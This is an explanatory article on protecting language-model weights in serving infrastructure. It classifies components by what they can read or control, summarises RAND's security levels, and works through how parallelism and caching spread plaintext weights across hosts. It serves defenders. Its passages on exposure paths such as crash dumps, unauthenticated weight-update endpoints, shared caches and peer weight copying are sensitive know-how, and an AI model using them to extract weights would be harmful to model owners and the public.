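# Trust boundaries in language model serving: which components hold the weights and which see only tokens

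## What a model server holds and who must trust whom

Language model serving means running a trained model for people who send it text, usually through an API, which lets other programs send requests over the internet. A request to a commercial model passes through gateways, routers and schedulers before reaching a model server, the program that loads the model onto accelerators (specialised chips, mostly GPUs) and runs it. Few of the machines on that path need the model. The others handle text, or data they cannot decrypt. Engineers separate the two groups with trust boundaries, where one side does not rely on the other to behave correctly and so checks or encrypts whatever crosses.

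### The weights, and why a copy is enough

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they normally stay fixed while the model serves users. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These weights take up terabytes on disk. The architecture, which specifies the model's calculations and their order, is tiny by comparison, and an engineer can memorize it.

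Someone who copies a model's weights needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two further requirements: hardware to run the model on and the architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one). The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

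The theft of a model's weights also cannot be undone. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its API, but it cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that thieves can remove the safety training that the developer added before release. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

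### What sits in the server's memory

A model server first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the output one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token requires another pass through the weights. The server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. It also batches requests from different users, running them together because fetching the weights from memory takes about as long for one request as for many.

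The documentation of SGLang, an open-source model server, names two regions of memory that an administrator can restore after a pause: `weights` and `kv_cache`. The `weights` region holds the model's parameters, the developer's most valuable asset, and `kv_cache` holds data computed from the private text of many users who are strangers to one another.

The weights and the text must both be unencrypted when the server runs the model. Inference multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the text and adds up the products. If a weight is 0.5 and the incoming number is 3, the chip must produce 1.5. Ordinary encryption turns the 0.5 into bits that have no usable relation to it, and multiplying those bits by 3 gives a result that no key can decrypt to 1.5. Operators should encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but plaintext weights (weights in unencrypted form) must exist somewhere during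 computation.

Homomorphic encryption is the exception, because it lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the client can open. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at scale in June 2025, and it has become a good deal faster since. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt (about a hundred words) on one Nvidia H100 accelerator, using Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights. By November, You, Yang and colleagues, in *TurboFHE*, had reduced the time for the same model and prompt length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

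Without encryption, the same job should take around ten milliseconds on an H100. The model's eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 16 gigabytes. The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, and the arithmetic takes no longer than the reading. Encryption therefore still makes the job close to ten thousand times slower on one accelerator, for a model hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones. These figures cover only processing the prompt, not generating an answer.

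Besides being slow, the design by Fan and colleagues does not protect the model's weights. It encrypts the user's prompt, but the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the threat model treats them as public information. Even at full speed, the design would hide the text from the operator but not the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would mean that every multiplication involved two encrypted numbers, which requires even more computation.

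### Three parties and what each wants hidden

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a model that one company trained and another company hosts in its cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the three roles in this arrangement.

The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model, though a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model on its own data may own the result. It wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two parties without having to trust them. The data owner, here the hospital, wants the same for its inputs and the model's outputs. The service provider, or operator, runs the machines. Some operators rent out infrastructure on which the model owner builds its own service, while others sell inference as a ready-made service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI. The operator has no secret of its own in this scheme, but it wants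 to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs.

A system can hide the model without hiding the data, and vice versa. If the operator decrypts the hospital's notes before forwarding them to a protected area where the model runs, it can read the notes even though the weights may be safe from it. The homomorphic systems above do the reverse, hiding the data from the operator while leaving the weights exposed. So a buyer learns very little from a claim of "confidential inference" until the seller specifies what is confidential, and from whom.

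Besides secrecy, the model owner needs to confirm that the program receiving its weights is the one it authorised, and that this program does not log or copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the equivalent check for the data owner as optional but beneficial. Without it, a hospital must take the model owner's word for what happens to the notes.

The roles often overlap. A developer that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator. There is then no legal boundary between the two roles, but the security boundary still matters because an attacker can bribe any employee or take over any account. The administrator of a machine that holds plaintext weights can usually read them, whoever employs that administrator. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct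 reach from the start of training.

Parties that do not trust one another need something they all trust, and in current designs that is mostly hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine whose memory the hardware shields from the host's operating system and administrators, though this protection has limits, especially against physical attacks. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the code running inside the TEE. A key management service (KMS) stores encryption keys and uses or releases them only as a policy allows, for example only to a TEE with the right attestation. With envelope encryption, the owner encrypts the weights with one key and then encrypts that key with a second one, which stays in the KMS. The encrypted weights and encrypted key can then sit together in ordinary storage, because no one can decrypt them without the KMS's permission.

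### How strong an attacker, and how strong a defence

Whether such measures are enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Capacity | Comparable effort | Budget | Head start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
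| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, their own access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
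| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. It groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3, even though insiders have far less money, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

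Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five capacities. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures of those below it. Up to SL3, RAND's measures for the weights mainly concern where they are stored, how they are transferred, and who may access them through which interface. SL4 is the first level whose measures include shielding the weights from the host machine while the model is running.

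It calls for trusted execution environments (TEEs) that meet three conditions. First, the TEE must resist physical attack, which RAND noted that GPU TEEs did not do in 2024. Second, the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and never leave it. Third, the TEE may run only signed code that has already been audited. That code decrypts the weights and runs the model, and it must be able to output only the model's response.

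For SL5, RAND proposed a device that did not exist. It would resemble a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep their most sensitive signing keys: others can ask the box to use a key, but nobody can take the key out. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves, perform inference and restricted fine-tuning, and enforce those restrictions in its circuits as well as its software. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5, public APIs included, to run on such devices, and wrote plainly that achieving the level was not currently possible. (It also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3. That must be a slip, since the standard stops at level 4.)

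The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing (computing inside attested TEEs) was the right next step for protecting weights.

RAND has not replaced the 2024 scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, as an extension of the 2024 framework. They reproduce the five capacities unchanged and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a new set of levels for ideas. Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, also keeps its levels in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where he proposes a national programme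 to reach the highest one.

The substantial revision came from outside RAND and concerns SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the frontier developers, released a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). RAND had imagined a new kind of sealed box, whereas the draft sets requirements for the accelerator. Data must reach the chip encrypted, only the chip may decrypt it, and the chip must encrypt it again before the host can access it. Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the memory isolation of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the host's processor, and that vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks.

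The draft also departs from RAND by giving its SL5 network no connection to any outside network and no publicly accessible components. It therefore covers a developer's internal use of a model and rules out a public API. Thiergart had already asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5. For a model that serves the public, SL4 is the realistic ceiling for now, with individual measures added from SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though she stressed that the estimate was not based on anything the companies had published.

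A security level describes a whole organisation, but an intruder starts from one place, such as a gateway, a storage account, or the laptop of an engineer who can deploy code. The question for each component is therefore what an attacker who fully controlled it could read, obtain or change. The threat model for confidential computing is similar, with the attacker already in control of everything outside the TEE. Checking what is in a component's memory is not enough, because a machine that has never held any weights may be able to request the key that decrypts all of them, or replace the program that the model server will run later.

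## Tracing a request and classifying each component

To answer that question for a whole service, an engineer needs a list of its components and of what passes through each one. In a hypothetical deployment, a developer serves a model with one trillion parameters (weights) at one byte each, so a full copy takes up one terabyte. The service has 50 hosts, or machines, with eight accelerators each. Every host serves a full copy, with 125 gigabytes on each accelerator, though some real services split one copy over several machines. The gateway, router and other supporting programs run on machines without accelerators. The developer stores the weights encrypted, and each host decrypts them when it starts its model server. None of the hosts uses a TEE.

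The proportions are realistic. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), published by the organisation that hosts the SGLang project, describes a trillion-parameter model, Ling-2.6-1T, on one host with eight Nvidia H20 accelerators. Each holds about 120 gigabytes of weights and only about 6 gigabytes of KV cache.

### The path of a request

A customer's program sends a prompt over TLS, the encryption protocol browsers use for https addresses. The connection ends at whichever machine holds the TLS private key, and the prompt stays encrypted until it gets there. Components after that machine handle readable text unless someone encrypts it again.

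In the example deployment, TLS ends at the API gateway, but operators can move this point. SGLang accepts a TLS key file, which lets the TLS connection run to the model server. A load balancer that has the TLS key can read every prompt. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which the client encrypts each request to a key generated inside a TEE, so the load balancer carries only ciphertext.

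The gateway checks the customer's API key, applies rate limits and reports usage to a billing service, which needs only account numbers and token counts. Model servers do little of this. According to *vLLM vs SGLang*, a comparison of the two code bases, vLLM (another widely used open-source model server) checks one shared key, cannot tell customers apart and has no built-in rate limiting.

Safety classifiers then check the prompt for signs of misuse. Many are language models with their own weights, but when the goal is to protect the large model, they count as components that only read text. An operator who also wants to protect a classifier's weights has to repeat the analysis for them.

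Next, the router picks one of the 50 hosts, using a list of their addresses and how busy each one is. A request runs faster on a host whose KV cache already covers the opening of the prompt, and a router that looks for such a host also has to read the prompt. SGLang's gateway routes this way and can also store customers' conversation histories.

The tokenizer converts the text into token numbers. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can convert the numbers back, and vocabularies are often public, so this step does not encrypt the text. A batch scheduler then groups the requests, and worker processes run the model on the accelerators.

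On the way back, a detokenizer turns the token numbers into text, output filters check it, and the gateway sends it to the customer. Copies may remain in logs. SGLang does not log requests by default. If an operator switches logging on, the standard setting records part of each prompt and answer, and the highest setting records both in full.

### Which steps share a process, a host or a credential

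Several of these steps happen inside the model server. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* and Mintlify's *Architecture Overview*, which covers SGLang, show that the two programs divide the work differently:

| Step | Process in vLLM | Process in SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving requests, tokenizing | API server | Main process |
| Scheduling batches | Engine core | Scheduler |
| Holding the weights, running the model | GPU workers, one per accelerator | Scheduler, one per accelerator |
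| Detokenizing | API server | Detokenizer |

On a host in the example deployment, vLLM would start one API server, one engine core and eight GPU workers. *SGLang LoRA Deep Dive* explains that SGLang runs one scheduler per accelerator, so it would also start ten processes. vLLM keeps the scheduler and the weights in separate processes, while SGLang puts them in the same one.

vLLM's process separation protects the weights less than it appears to, because one command starts all ten processes, normally under the same user account. That account must be able to open the weight files, so an attacker who took over the API server could open them too. vLLM's security guide also warns that a process may be able to read the credentials of another process under the same account.

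Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe the same arrangement in *Mind the Trust Gap*, where they built a private chat service on an H100 in confidential mode. The inference server ran on the ordinary processor and handled the readable text, the tokenizing and the weights. Protecting only the accelerator would have left all three exposed, so the processor needed a TEE as well.

Operators can move some of these steps to another machine. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* move tokenizing to a front end without accelerators, and its *Derenderer APIs* move detokenizing there too. The model server then receives and returns only token numbers. Nvidia's *Reference Guide* describes this as the default in Dynamo, the company's software for coordinating model servers.

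Developers often move tokenizing out of the model server for speed. PyTorch's *SMG* describes Shepherd Model Gateway, which Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud and Together AI use in production. Its developers made this change because Python normally runs only one thread at a time, which left expensive accelerators waiting for input.

The scheduler can stay where it is without being able to read the text, because it only decides when and where data should move. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of vLLM whose scheduler handles only ciphertext. A separate monitor holds the users' keys, loads the weights and starts each computation. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, compared with vLLM's 146,000. Throughput fell by at most 5% under full load. The design was meant to protect users' data. The scheduler might still be able to extract the weights, depending on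 which computations the monitor will run for it.

Credentials can also spread further than an operator intends. When vLLM runs its workers through Ray, a framework for distributing Python programs over many machines, it copies the launching process's environment variables to workers on other machines, except for a short list. These variables often contain passwords and access tokens, so a storage password meant for one front end can end up on every accelerator host. Ray also lets anyone who can connect to a cluster run code on any machine in it, so vLLM's security guide treats the whole cluster as one trust domain.

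### The path of the weights

The weights reach the accelerators by a different route. In the example deployment, a host fetches the encrypted weights from storage, obtains the key from the KMS and decrypts them to its local disk. The worker processes read the files into ordinary memory, cut each matrix into slices and copy the slices to the accelerators. When LMSYS started a Ling-2.6-1T server from files on a local disk, this last stage took 495 of the 527 seconds of startup.

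The weights then stay in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that they sit there in plaintext, in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order. Someone who obtained the raw contents of that memory could reconstruct the model without the serving software. By this point, the local disk, the ordinary memory and the link to the accelerator have also carried plaintext weights.

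Eight minutes is a long time for a service to be down, so developers have built shortcuts that add new places to obtain the weights. The LMSYS shortcut is a background process on each accelerator that keeps the weights in memory when the model server crashes. A new server connects to it through a local socket and has the weights in 0.63 seconds. The background process checks that the new server expects the same model, the same slicing and compatible software. These checks prevent errors but do not authenticate whatever connects. LMSYS lists security hardening as future work, so for now access to the socket should count as access to the weights.

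Other shortcuts copy weights between hosts. LMSYS (2025) describes a method in which a new SGLang server receives them from one that is already running. vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes a similar method for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, in which a planner directs the new server to a running copy. Nvidia's ModelExpress also checks for an existing copy before it loads a model. With any of these methods, a new host could obtain all the weights without contacting the KMS, so nothing unusual would appear in the KMS's records.

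### Four classes and one rule

With both paths written down, the engineer can assign each component to one of four classes:

- A weight holder has all or part of the plaintext weights in its memory or on its disk.
- An indirect holder does not have the weights but can obtain them, for example by releasing a key or changing the code that a weight holder runs.
- A token-only component handles prompts or outputs in readable form and can neither read nor obtain the weights.
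- A ciphertext carrier moves or stores encrypted weights or text and cannot decrypt them.

A component that fits more than one description is classified under the first that applies. A billing service that receives only account numbers and token counts fits no description exactly, but it can go with the ciphertext carriers because it can read neither the weights nor the text.

The procedure has four steps:

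1. List the components, including user accounts, build systems and administrators' laptops as well as the programs on the request path.
2. For each one, record what it can read, which keys and credentials it has, and what it can reconfigure.
3. Give each component a first class on the basis of what it can read or decrypt by itself.
4. Go through the list again and reclassify as an indirect holder anything that can control a weight holder or an indirect holder. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

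"Control" here means being able to change the code a component runs, use its credentials, or make it send weights or keys elsewhere. Being able to stop a component does not count. For example, Cohere's infrastructure operator can shut down the TEE that runs a model but is not supposed to be able to read the TEE's contents.

In mathematical terms, the fourth step computes reachability in a graph. Let S₀ be the set of weight holders and indirect holders after step three. Each pass then produces

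S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ∪ {c : c controls some member of Sₖ}

and the procedure stops when S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ. Every pass except the last adds at least one component, so a list of n components needs at most n passes.

In the example deployment, S₀ contains the model servers and the KMS. It includes the KMS because many accounts can read the encrypted weights, so the key is what an attacker would lack. The first pass adds the image registry, which stores the hosts' packaged software, and usually the orchestration system, which tells each host what to run. The second pass adds the build system, because it writes to the registry. The third adds the laptop of an engineer who can change the build system without anyone else's approval. A fourth pass adds nothing. The laptop ends up in the same class as the KMS even though it has never held any weights.

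If a change to the build system needs approval from two engineers, their laptops are an indirect holder only as a pair, so the list should contain the pair as one entry.

The table gives the result for the example deployment with vLLM in its usual layout, assuming that each host accepts only inference requests from the router and rejects altered weight files.

| Component | Can read | Keys and credentials | Can reconfigure | Class |
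|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer before the gateway | Encrypted requests | None | Which gateway receives a request | Ciphertext carrier |
| API gateway | Prompts, outputs | TLS private key | Which requests go through | Token-only component |
| Billing service | Account numbers, token counts | Access to account records | Spending limits | Ciphertext carrier |
| Safety classifiers, output filters | Prompts, outputs | None for the large model | Which text goes through | Token-only component |
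| Router | Prompts, outputs, stored conversations | Key for inference requests | Which host receives a request | Token-only component |
| vLLM's API server and engine core | Text, token numbers | Account that can open the weight files | The worker processes | Indirect holder |
| vLLM's GPU workers and the accelerators | Weights, token numbers, KV cache | The same account | The running model | Weight holder |
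| Host operating system | All ordinary memory and local disks | Administrator rights | Everything on the host | Weight holder |
| Weight storage | Encrypted weights | None | Nothing that hosts will accept | Ciphertext carrier |
| KMS | Key requests | Key to the weights | Who receives the key | Indirect holder |
| Image registry, build system | Software | Right to publish software | Code on the model hosts | Indirect holder |
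| Engineer's laptop | Source code | Engineer's login | The build system | Indirect holder |
| Log store | Prompts, outputs | None | Nothing | Token-only component |
| Monitoring agent with administrator rights | All ordinary memory and local disks | Administrator rights | Everything on the host | Indirect holder |
| Store for full accelerator crash dumps | Weights, KV cache | None | Nothing | Weight holder |

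Only three rows describe components that run the model or its host machine. Of the other components, five can obtain the weights, and a sixth already has them on the disk where crash dumps collect.

### Classing a component by its purpose

The monitoring agent is an indirect holder because it has administrator rights, which an attacker who took it over would inherit. An engineer might mistakenly class it as harmless because its job is to report temperatures and response times.

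Network access can mislead in the same way. Suppose an administrator opens the server's network port so that a monitoring system can call vLLM's `/health` address to check that the server is running. The same port accepts requests to `/pause`, which stops the model, and `/update_weights`, which can replace its weights. According to vLLM's security guide, neither requires the API key, even when the operator has set one. This access lets the caller change how the model behaves for every customer, but it does not by itself make the caller an indirect holder, because replacing the weights does not give the caller a copy of the old ones.

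If the operator has left vLLM's development mode on, the port also accepts a command that runs arbitrary methods on the model server, which makes the monitoring system an indirect holder. The guide recommends a reverse proxy (a server that filters incoming requests) that forwards only requests to addresses the operator has listed. If the proxy forwards only `/health`, the monitoring system can check the server's health but can't do anything else. SGLang offers a separate administrator key for weight updates and similar commands, which helps only if the operator sets one.

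A file server that looks like plain storage can also be an indirect holder. vLLM saves compiled code in a cache directory and later loads it without checking whether anyone has altered it. Some of the file formats can run code as they load. If the 50 hosts shared one cache directory to save compilation time, anyone who could write to it might be able to run code on all 50. The file server would remain an indirect holder until the operator made the cache private to each host or limited writing to a trusted build system.

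### Forgetting debuggers, crash dumps, monitoring agents and backups

Diagrams of the request path usually leave out debugging tools. A debugger can read another program's memory, so an account that can attach one to a GPU worker can obtain weights.

Crash dumps are easier to miss because no one has to be present when they are written. A core dump is a file with the contents of a program's memory when it failed. If an operator enables core dumps for Nvidia accelerators, the dumps include the accelerator's memory by default, according to Nvidia's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) puts their size at hundreds of gigabytes for large models, calls full dumps impractical and lists the settings that leave the memory out. It lists them to save disk space, but they also keep the weights out of the dump. In the example deployment, a full dump from one accelerator would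 contain an eighth of the model, and dumps from all eight on a host would contain all of it.

SGLang has an option that saves crash information in one folder. The folder receives recently completed requests, requests in progress and, on Nvidia hardware, any accelerator core dumps. An operator who sends this folder to an outside contractor for analysis shares customers' prompts and possibly part of the model.

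Snapshots for fast restarts create a similar file on purpose. *Cloudburst*, which explains how to restart SGLang quickly, describes saving the server's weight memory to a file so that the next start doesn't have to process the original weight files again. If a nightly backup copies that file or the decrypted weight files, the backup system becomes a weight holder. It remains one for as long as it keeps those backups, even if the operator deletes the original.

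## Counting the machines that hold plaintext weights

In the example deployment, each of the 50 hosts serves a full copy of the model, so the weight holders are easy to count. Many large services spread one copy over several hosts, and some use different hosts for prefill and decode. An engineer then has to work out what share of the weights each host holds and how many hosts an attacker would need to take over to assemble the whole model.

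### Splitting a model over accelerators

Tensor parallelism splits every large matrix in the model across accelerators. With eight accelerators, each one stores an eighth of each matrix, multiplies its slice by the incoming numbers and combines its partial results with those of the other seven. The example deployment works this way, so each of its accelerators holds 125 gigabytes of weights.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation. With two hosts, the first runs half of the layers and sends its intermediate results to the second, which runs the rest. For models too large for one host, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism inside each host and pipeline parallelism between hosts. On two hosts with eight accelerators each, each host holds half of the model and each accelerator holds a sixteenth.

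Developers also split models that would fit on one host. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes serving a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on hosts with eight Nvidia H20 accelerators each. One host could hold the weights, but its KV cache had room for only one request at a time when prompts were a million tokens long. Two hosts in a pipeline could handle four, and the team preferred this setup for production even though it generated each answer more slowly.

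Most layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many subnetworks called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 256 of these experts per layer, which uses eight for each token along with one shared expert that processes every token. Expert parallelism places whole experts on different accelerators, so a token's intermediate results travel to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts, and the experts' outputs travel back.

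The remaining weights belong mostly to the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, and are small enough to duplicate. According to vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, every accelerator gets all the attention weights unless the operator also slices them with tensor parallelism. Without that slicing, each accelerator in one of these groups holds all the attention weights and a small share of the rest of the model.

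Another reason operators separate prefill from decode is that prefill does a lot of arithmetic at once, so one user's long prompt can delay everyone else's next token if both stages share an accelerator. With separate pools, a prefill host sends the finished KV cache to a decode host. Both stages use the weights, and *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that each prefill or decode instance must hold a complete copy of the model.

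### Holders, copies and hosts per copy

Suppose the operator of the example deployment reorganises the same 50 hosts. Eighteen become prefill units, each with a full copy of the weights split across its eight accelerators. The other 32 form four decode groups, each with eight hosts (64 accelerators) that share one copy through expert parallelism. Assume that every accelerator in a decode group holds the same 3% of the parameters and an equal share of the other 97%.

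Each decode accelerator then holds 30 gigabytes of duplicated parameters and 970 ÷ 64 ≈ 15.2 gigabytes of experts. The eight accelerators on a host have different experts but the same duplicated parameters, so the host holds 30 + 8 × 15.2 ≈ 151 gigabytes of distinct weights, or 15% of the model. In general, the share on one host is

r + (1 − r) × h/G

where r is the duplicated fraction, h the number of accelerators per host and G the number per group.

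| Measure | Full copy on every host | Separate prefill and decode pools |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts with plaintext weights | 50 | 50 |
| Complete copies in accelerator memory | 50 | 22 |
| Fewest hosts that yield a complete copy | 1 | 1 from the prefill pool, 8 from the decode pool |
| Share of the model on one host | 100% | 100% for prefill, 15% for decode |
| Accelerator memory filled with weights | 50 TB | About 30 TB |

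For a fleet of fixed size, this style of serving doesn't increase the number of hosts that hold weights. Every host that runs part of the model needs weights, so 50 hosts hold them before and after, and the number of complete copies falls by more than half.

The claim is right about the number of hosts per copy. A developer with little traffic could serve the model from one host, while the smallest version with separate prefill and decode pools would need nine hosts and hold two copies. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's smallest units in 2024 were four hosts for prefill and 40 for decode, although vLLM's documentation includes a command to run a version of the same model on one host. *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025) predicts that small systems will keep prefill and decode on the same accelerators, partly because separating them duplicates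 the weights.

The number of hosts holding plaintext weights is the number of machines the operator has to patch, monitor and physically guard. The smallest number of hosts that together hold a complete copy is a better guide to how much an attacker can get from a single break-in. The number of copies is little use for either purpose. In the example it dropped from 50 to 22, but an attacker who can choose a target still needs only one prefill host to get a complete copy.

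An attacker confined to the decode pool would need eight hosts to get the whole model, one for each share of the experts. The hosts could come from different groups if all the groups distribute their experts in the same way. Seven hosts would yield 88% of the model, which might still run in a degraded form if the gating network selected only from the experts on those hosts.

To raise the overall minimum, the operator would have to split the prefill copies too. If the 18 prefill hosts formed nine two-host pipelines, the fleet would still have 50 holders, but it would have 13 complete copies, and an attacker would need at least two hosts to obtain one.

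### Group sizes in recent deployments

The assumption about duplicated parameters is realistic. According to Wu and colleagues, experts make up 95% of the weights in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 96% in GLM-5.1 and 98% in MiniMax-M2.7. If every host in the group held a copy of all the remaining 2 to 5%, a decode host in the example would hold between 14% and 17% of the model.

Group sizes vary much more. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek layout whose decode groups are smaller than those used in 2024. *ISER-MoE* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a rack of Nvidia GB300 accelerators, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports on an Nvidia model that fits on one of the company's Vera Rubin accelerators.

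| Deployment | Accelerators per prefill copy | Accelerators per decode copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 32 | 320 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, 2025 | 32 | 144 | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20, 2026 | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300, 2026 | 8 | 16 or 32 | *ISER-MoE* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, 2026 | 1 | 1 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

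The 2026 groups are far smaller than DeepSeek's 2024 groups, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3. The groups come from different organisations with different hardware, so the table is weak evidence of a trend. Larger groups are still practical. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes expert parallelism over all 72 accelerators in a rack.

Smaller groups put more of the model on each host. With 32 accelerators on four hosts and 5% of the parameters duplicated, each host holds 29% of the model. In the Nemotron 3.5 Super test, seven accelerators ran prefill, four ran decode, and each held the entire model. Separating the stages raised output per accelerator by about 10%. It did not change the number of copies, because the ordinary layout also put a full copy on each accelerator.

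Two research designs would remove the complete copy of the weights from the prefill side. In one, Wu and colleagues place the experts on accelerators that both stages share, so an accelerator dedicated to prefill or decode needs only attention weights, which are under 5% of the model. Their system handled up to twice as many requests within its latency targets as one with fully separate copies. The number of hosts an attacker would need to compromise to obtain all the weights then depends on how widely the operator spreads the shared experts.

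*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) instead uses a smaller network for prefill. Its developers trained the small and full networks together so that the full one could continue from the small one's KV cache without conversion. A prefill host would then hold only the smaller network.

### Weights that the count leaves out

These figures cover only accelerator memory, and the hosts' disks and ordinary memory can hold far more of the model. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* advises operators to download the model to every host or put it on a file system that every host can read. In the example deployment, each host decrypts the whole model to its local disk before loading it. If the operator keeps that procedure after the reorganisation, every decode host has 15% of the model on its accelerators but 100% on its disk. The fleet again has 50 complete copies, and an attacker could get the whole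 model from any one host.

Deleting the files after loading helps, but each host still has the full model for several minutes every time it starts. The operator can avoid this by preparing separate files for each host's share in advance and encrypting them under different keys, so that a decode host never receives the rest of the model.

Duplicated experts also raise the share of the weights on each host. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, so operators place extra copies on other accelerators. For DeepSeek-V3, one extra expert per accelerator takes about 2.4 gigabytes, according to vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*. On a host with eight accelerators, that comes to 19 gigabytes, or nearly 3% of the model at one byte per parameter.

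The set of experts on a host can also change while the service runs. In 2024, DeepSeek revised its set of duplicated experts about every ten minutes. If enabled, vLLM's load balancer redistributes experts every 3,000 steps by default, or every 90 seconds at 30 milliseconds a step. An attacker who stays on one host can save each expert that arrives.

If the balancer in the example placed experts at random, one decode host would have held a fraction 1 − (7/8)ⁿ of them after n placements, or 74% after ten and 93% after twenty. Real balancers follow demand, so rarely used experts might take much longer to arrive or never arrive. Apart from the duplicates, DeepSeek's prefill balancer moved experts only within a host. Even so, the 15% figure describes a single moment, and an attacker who waited could collect more from the same machine.

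*ISER-MoE* takes duplication further by copying popular experts into spare slots while requests are running. The network switch makes the copies, so plaintext weights pass through a device that an engineer might have assumed carried only ciphertext. This lowered 90th-percentile latency by only 3 to 4%.

Hosts can also get their weights from one another, through the peer-to-peer loading that several model servers offer. *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (Alroy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a group that is already serving users. A new worker starts with placeholder values. The existing workers send it the attention weights and other non-expert parameters, and the load balancer then moves experts to it.

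A host that joins this way does not need a full checkpoint on its disk, but the operator now has to protect the connections between workers as carefully as the weight files. A single API call starts the resizing, and vLLM does not require an API key for it, according to vLLM's security guide. Anyone who can both add a machine to the cluster and make that call should count as an indirect holder of the weights.

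Standby replicas are easy to miss because they serve no traffic. Wu and colleagues note that one failed accelerator can stall a whole group, so operators have a reason to keep spares loaded. Two spare prefill hosts and one spare decode group would bring the example to 60 holders and 25 copies. A host taken out of service also stays on the list until somebody clears its memory and deletes its files.

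### What travels between workers

Most traffic between workers contains no weights. In tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, the accelerators exchange intermediate results computed from users' text, often through collective communication, in which a group sends and combines data in one operation. Someone who recorded all of an expert's inputs and outputs would have examples for training an imitation of it, but not its weights.

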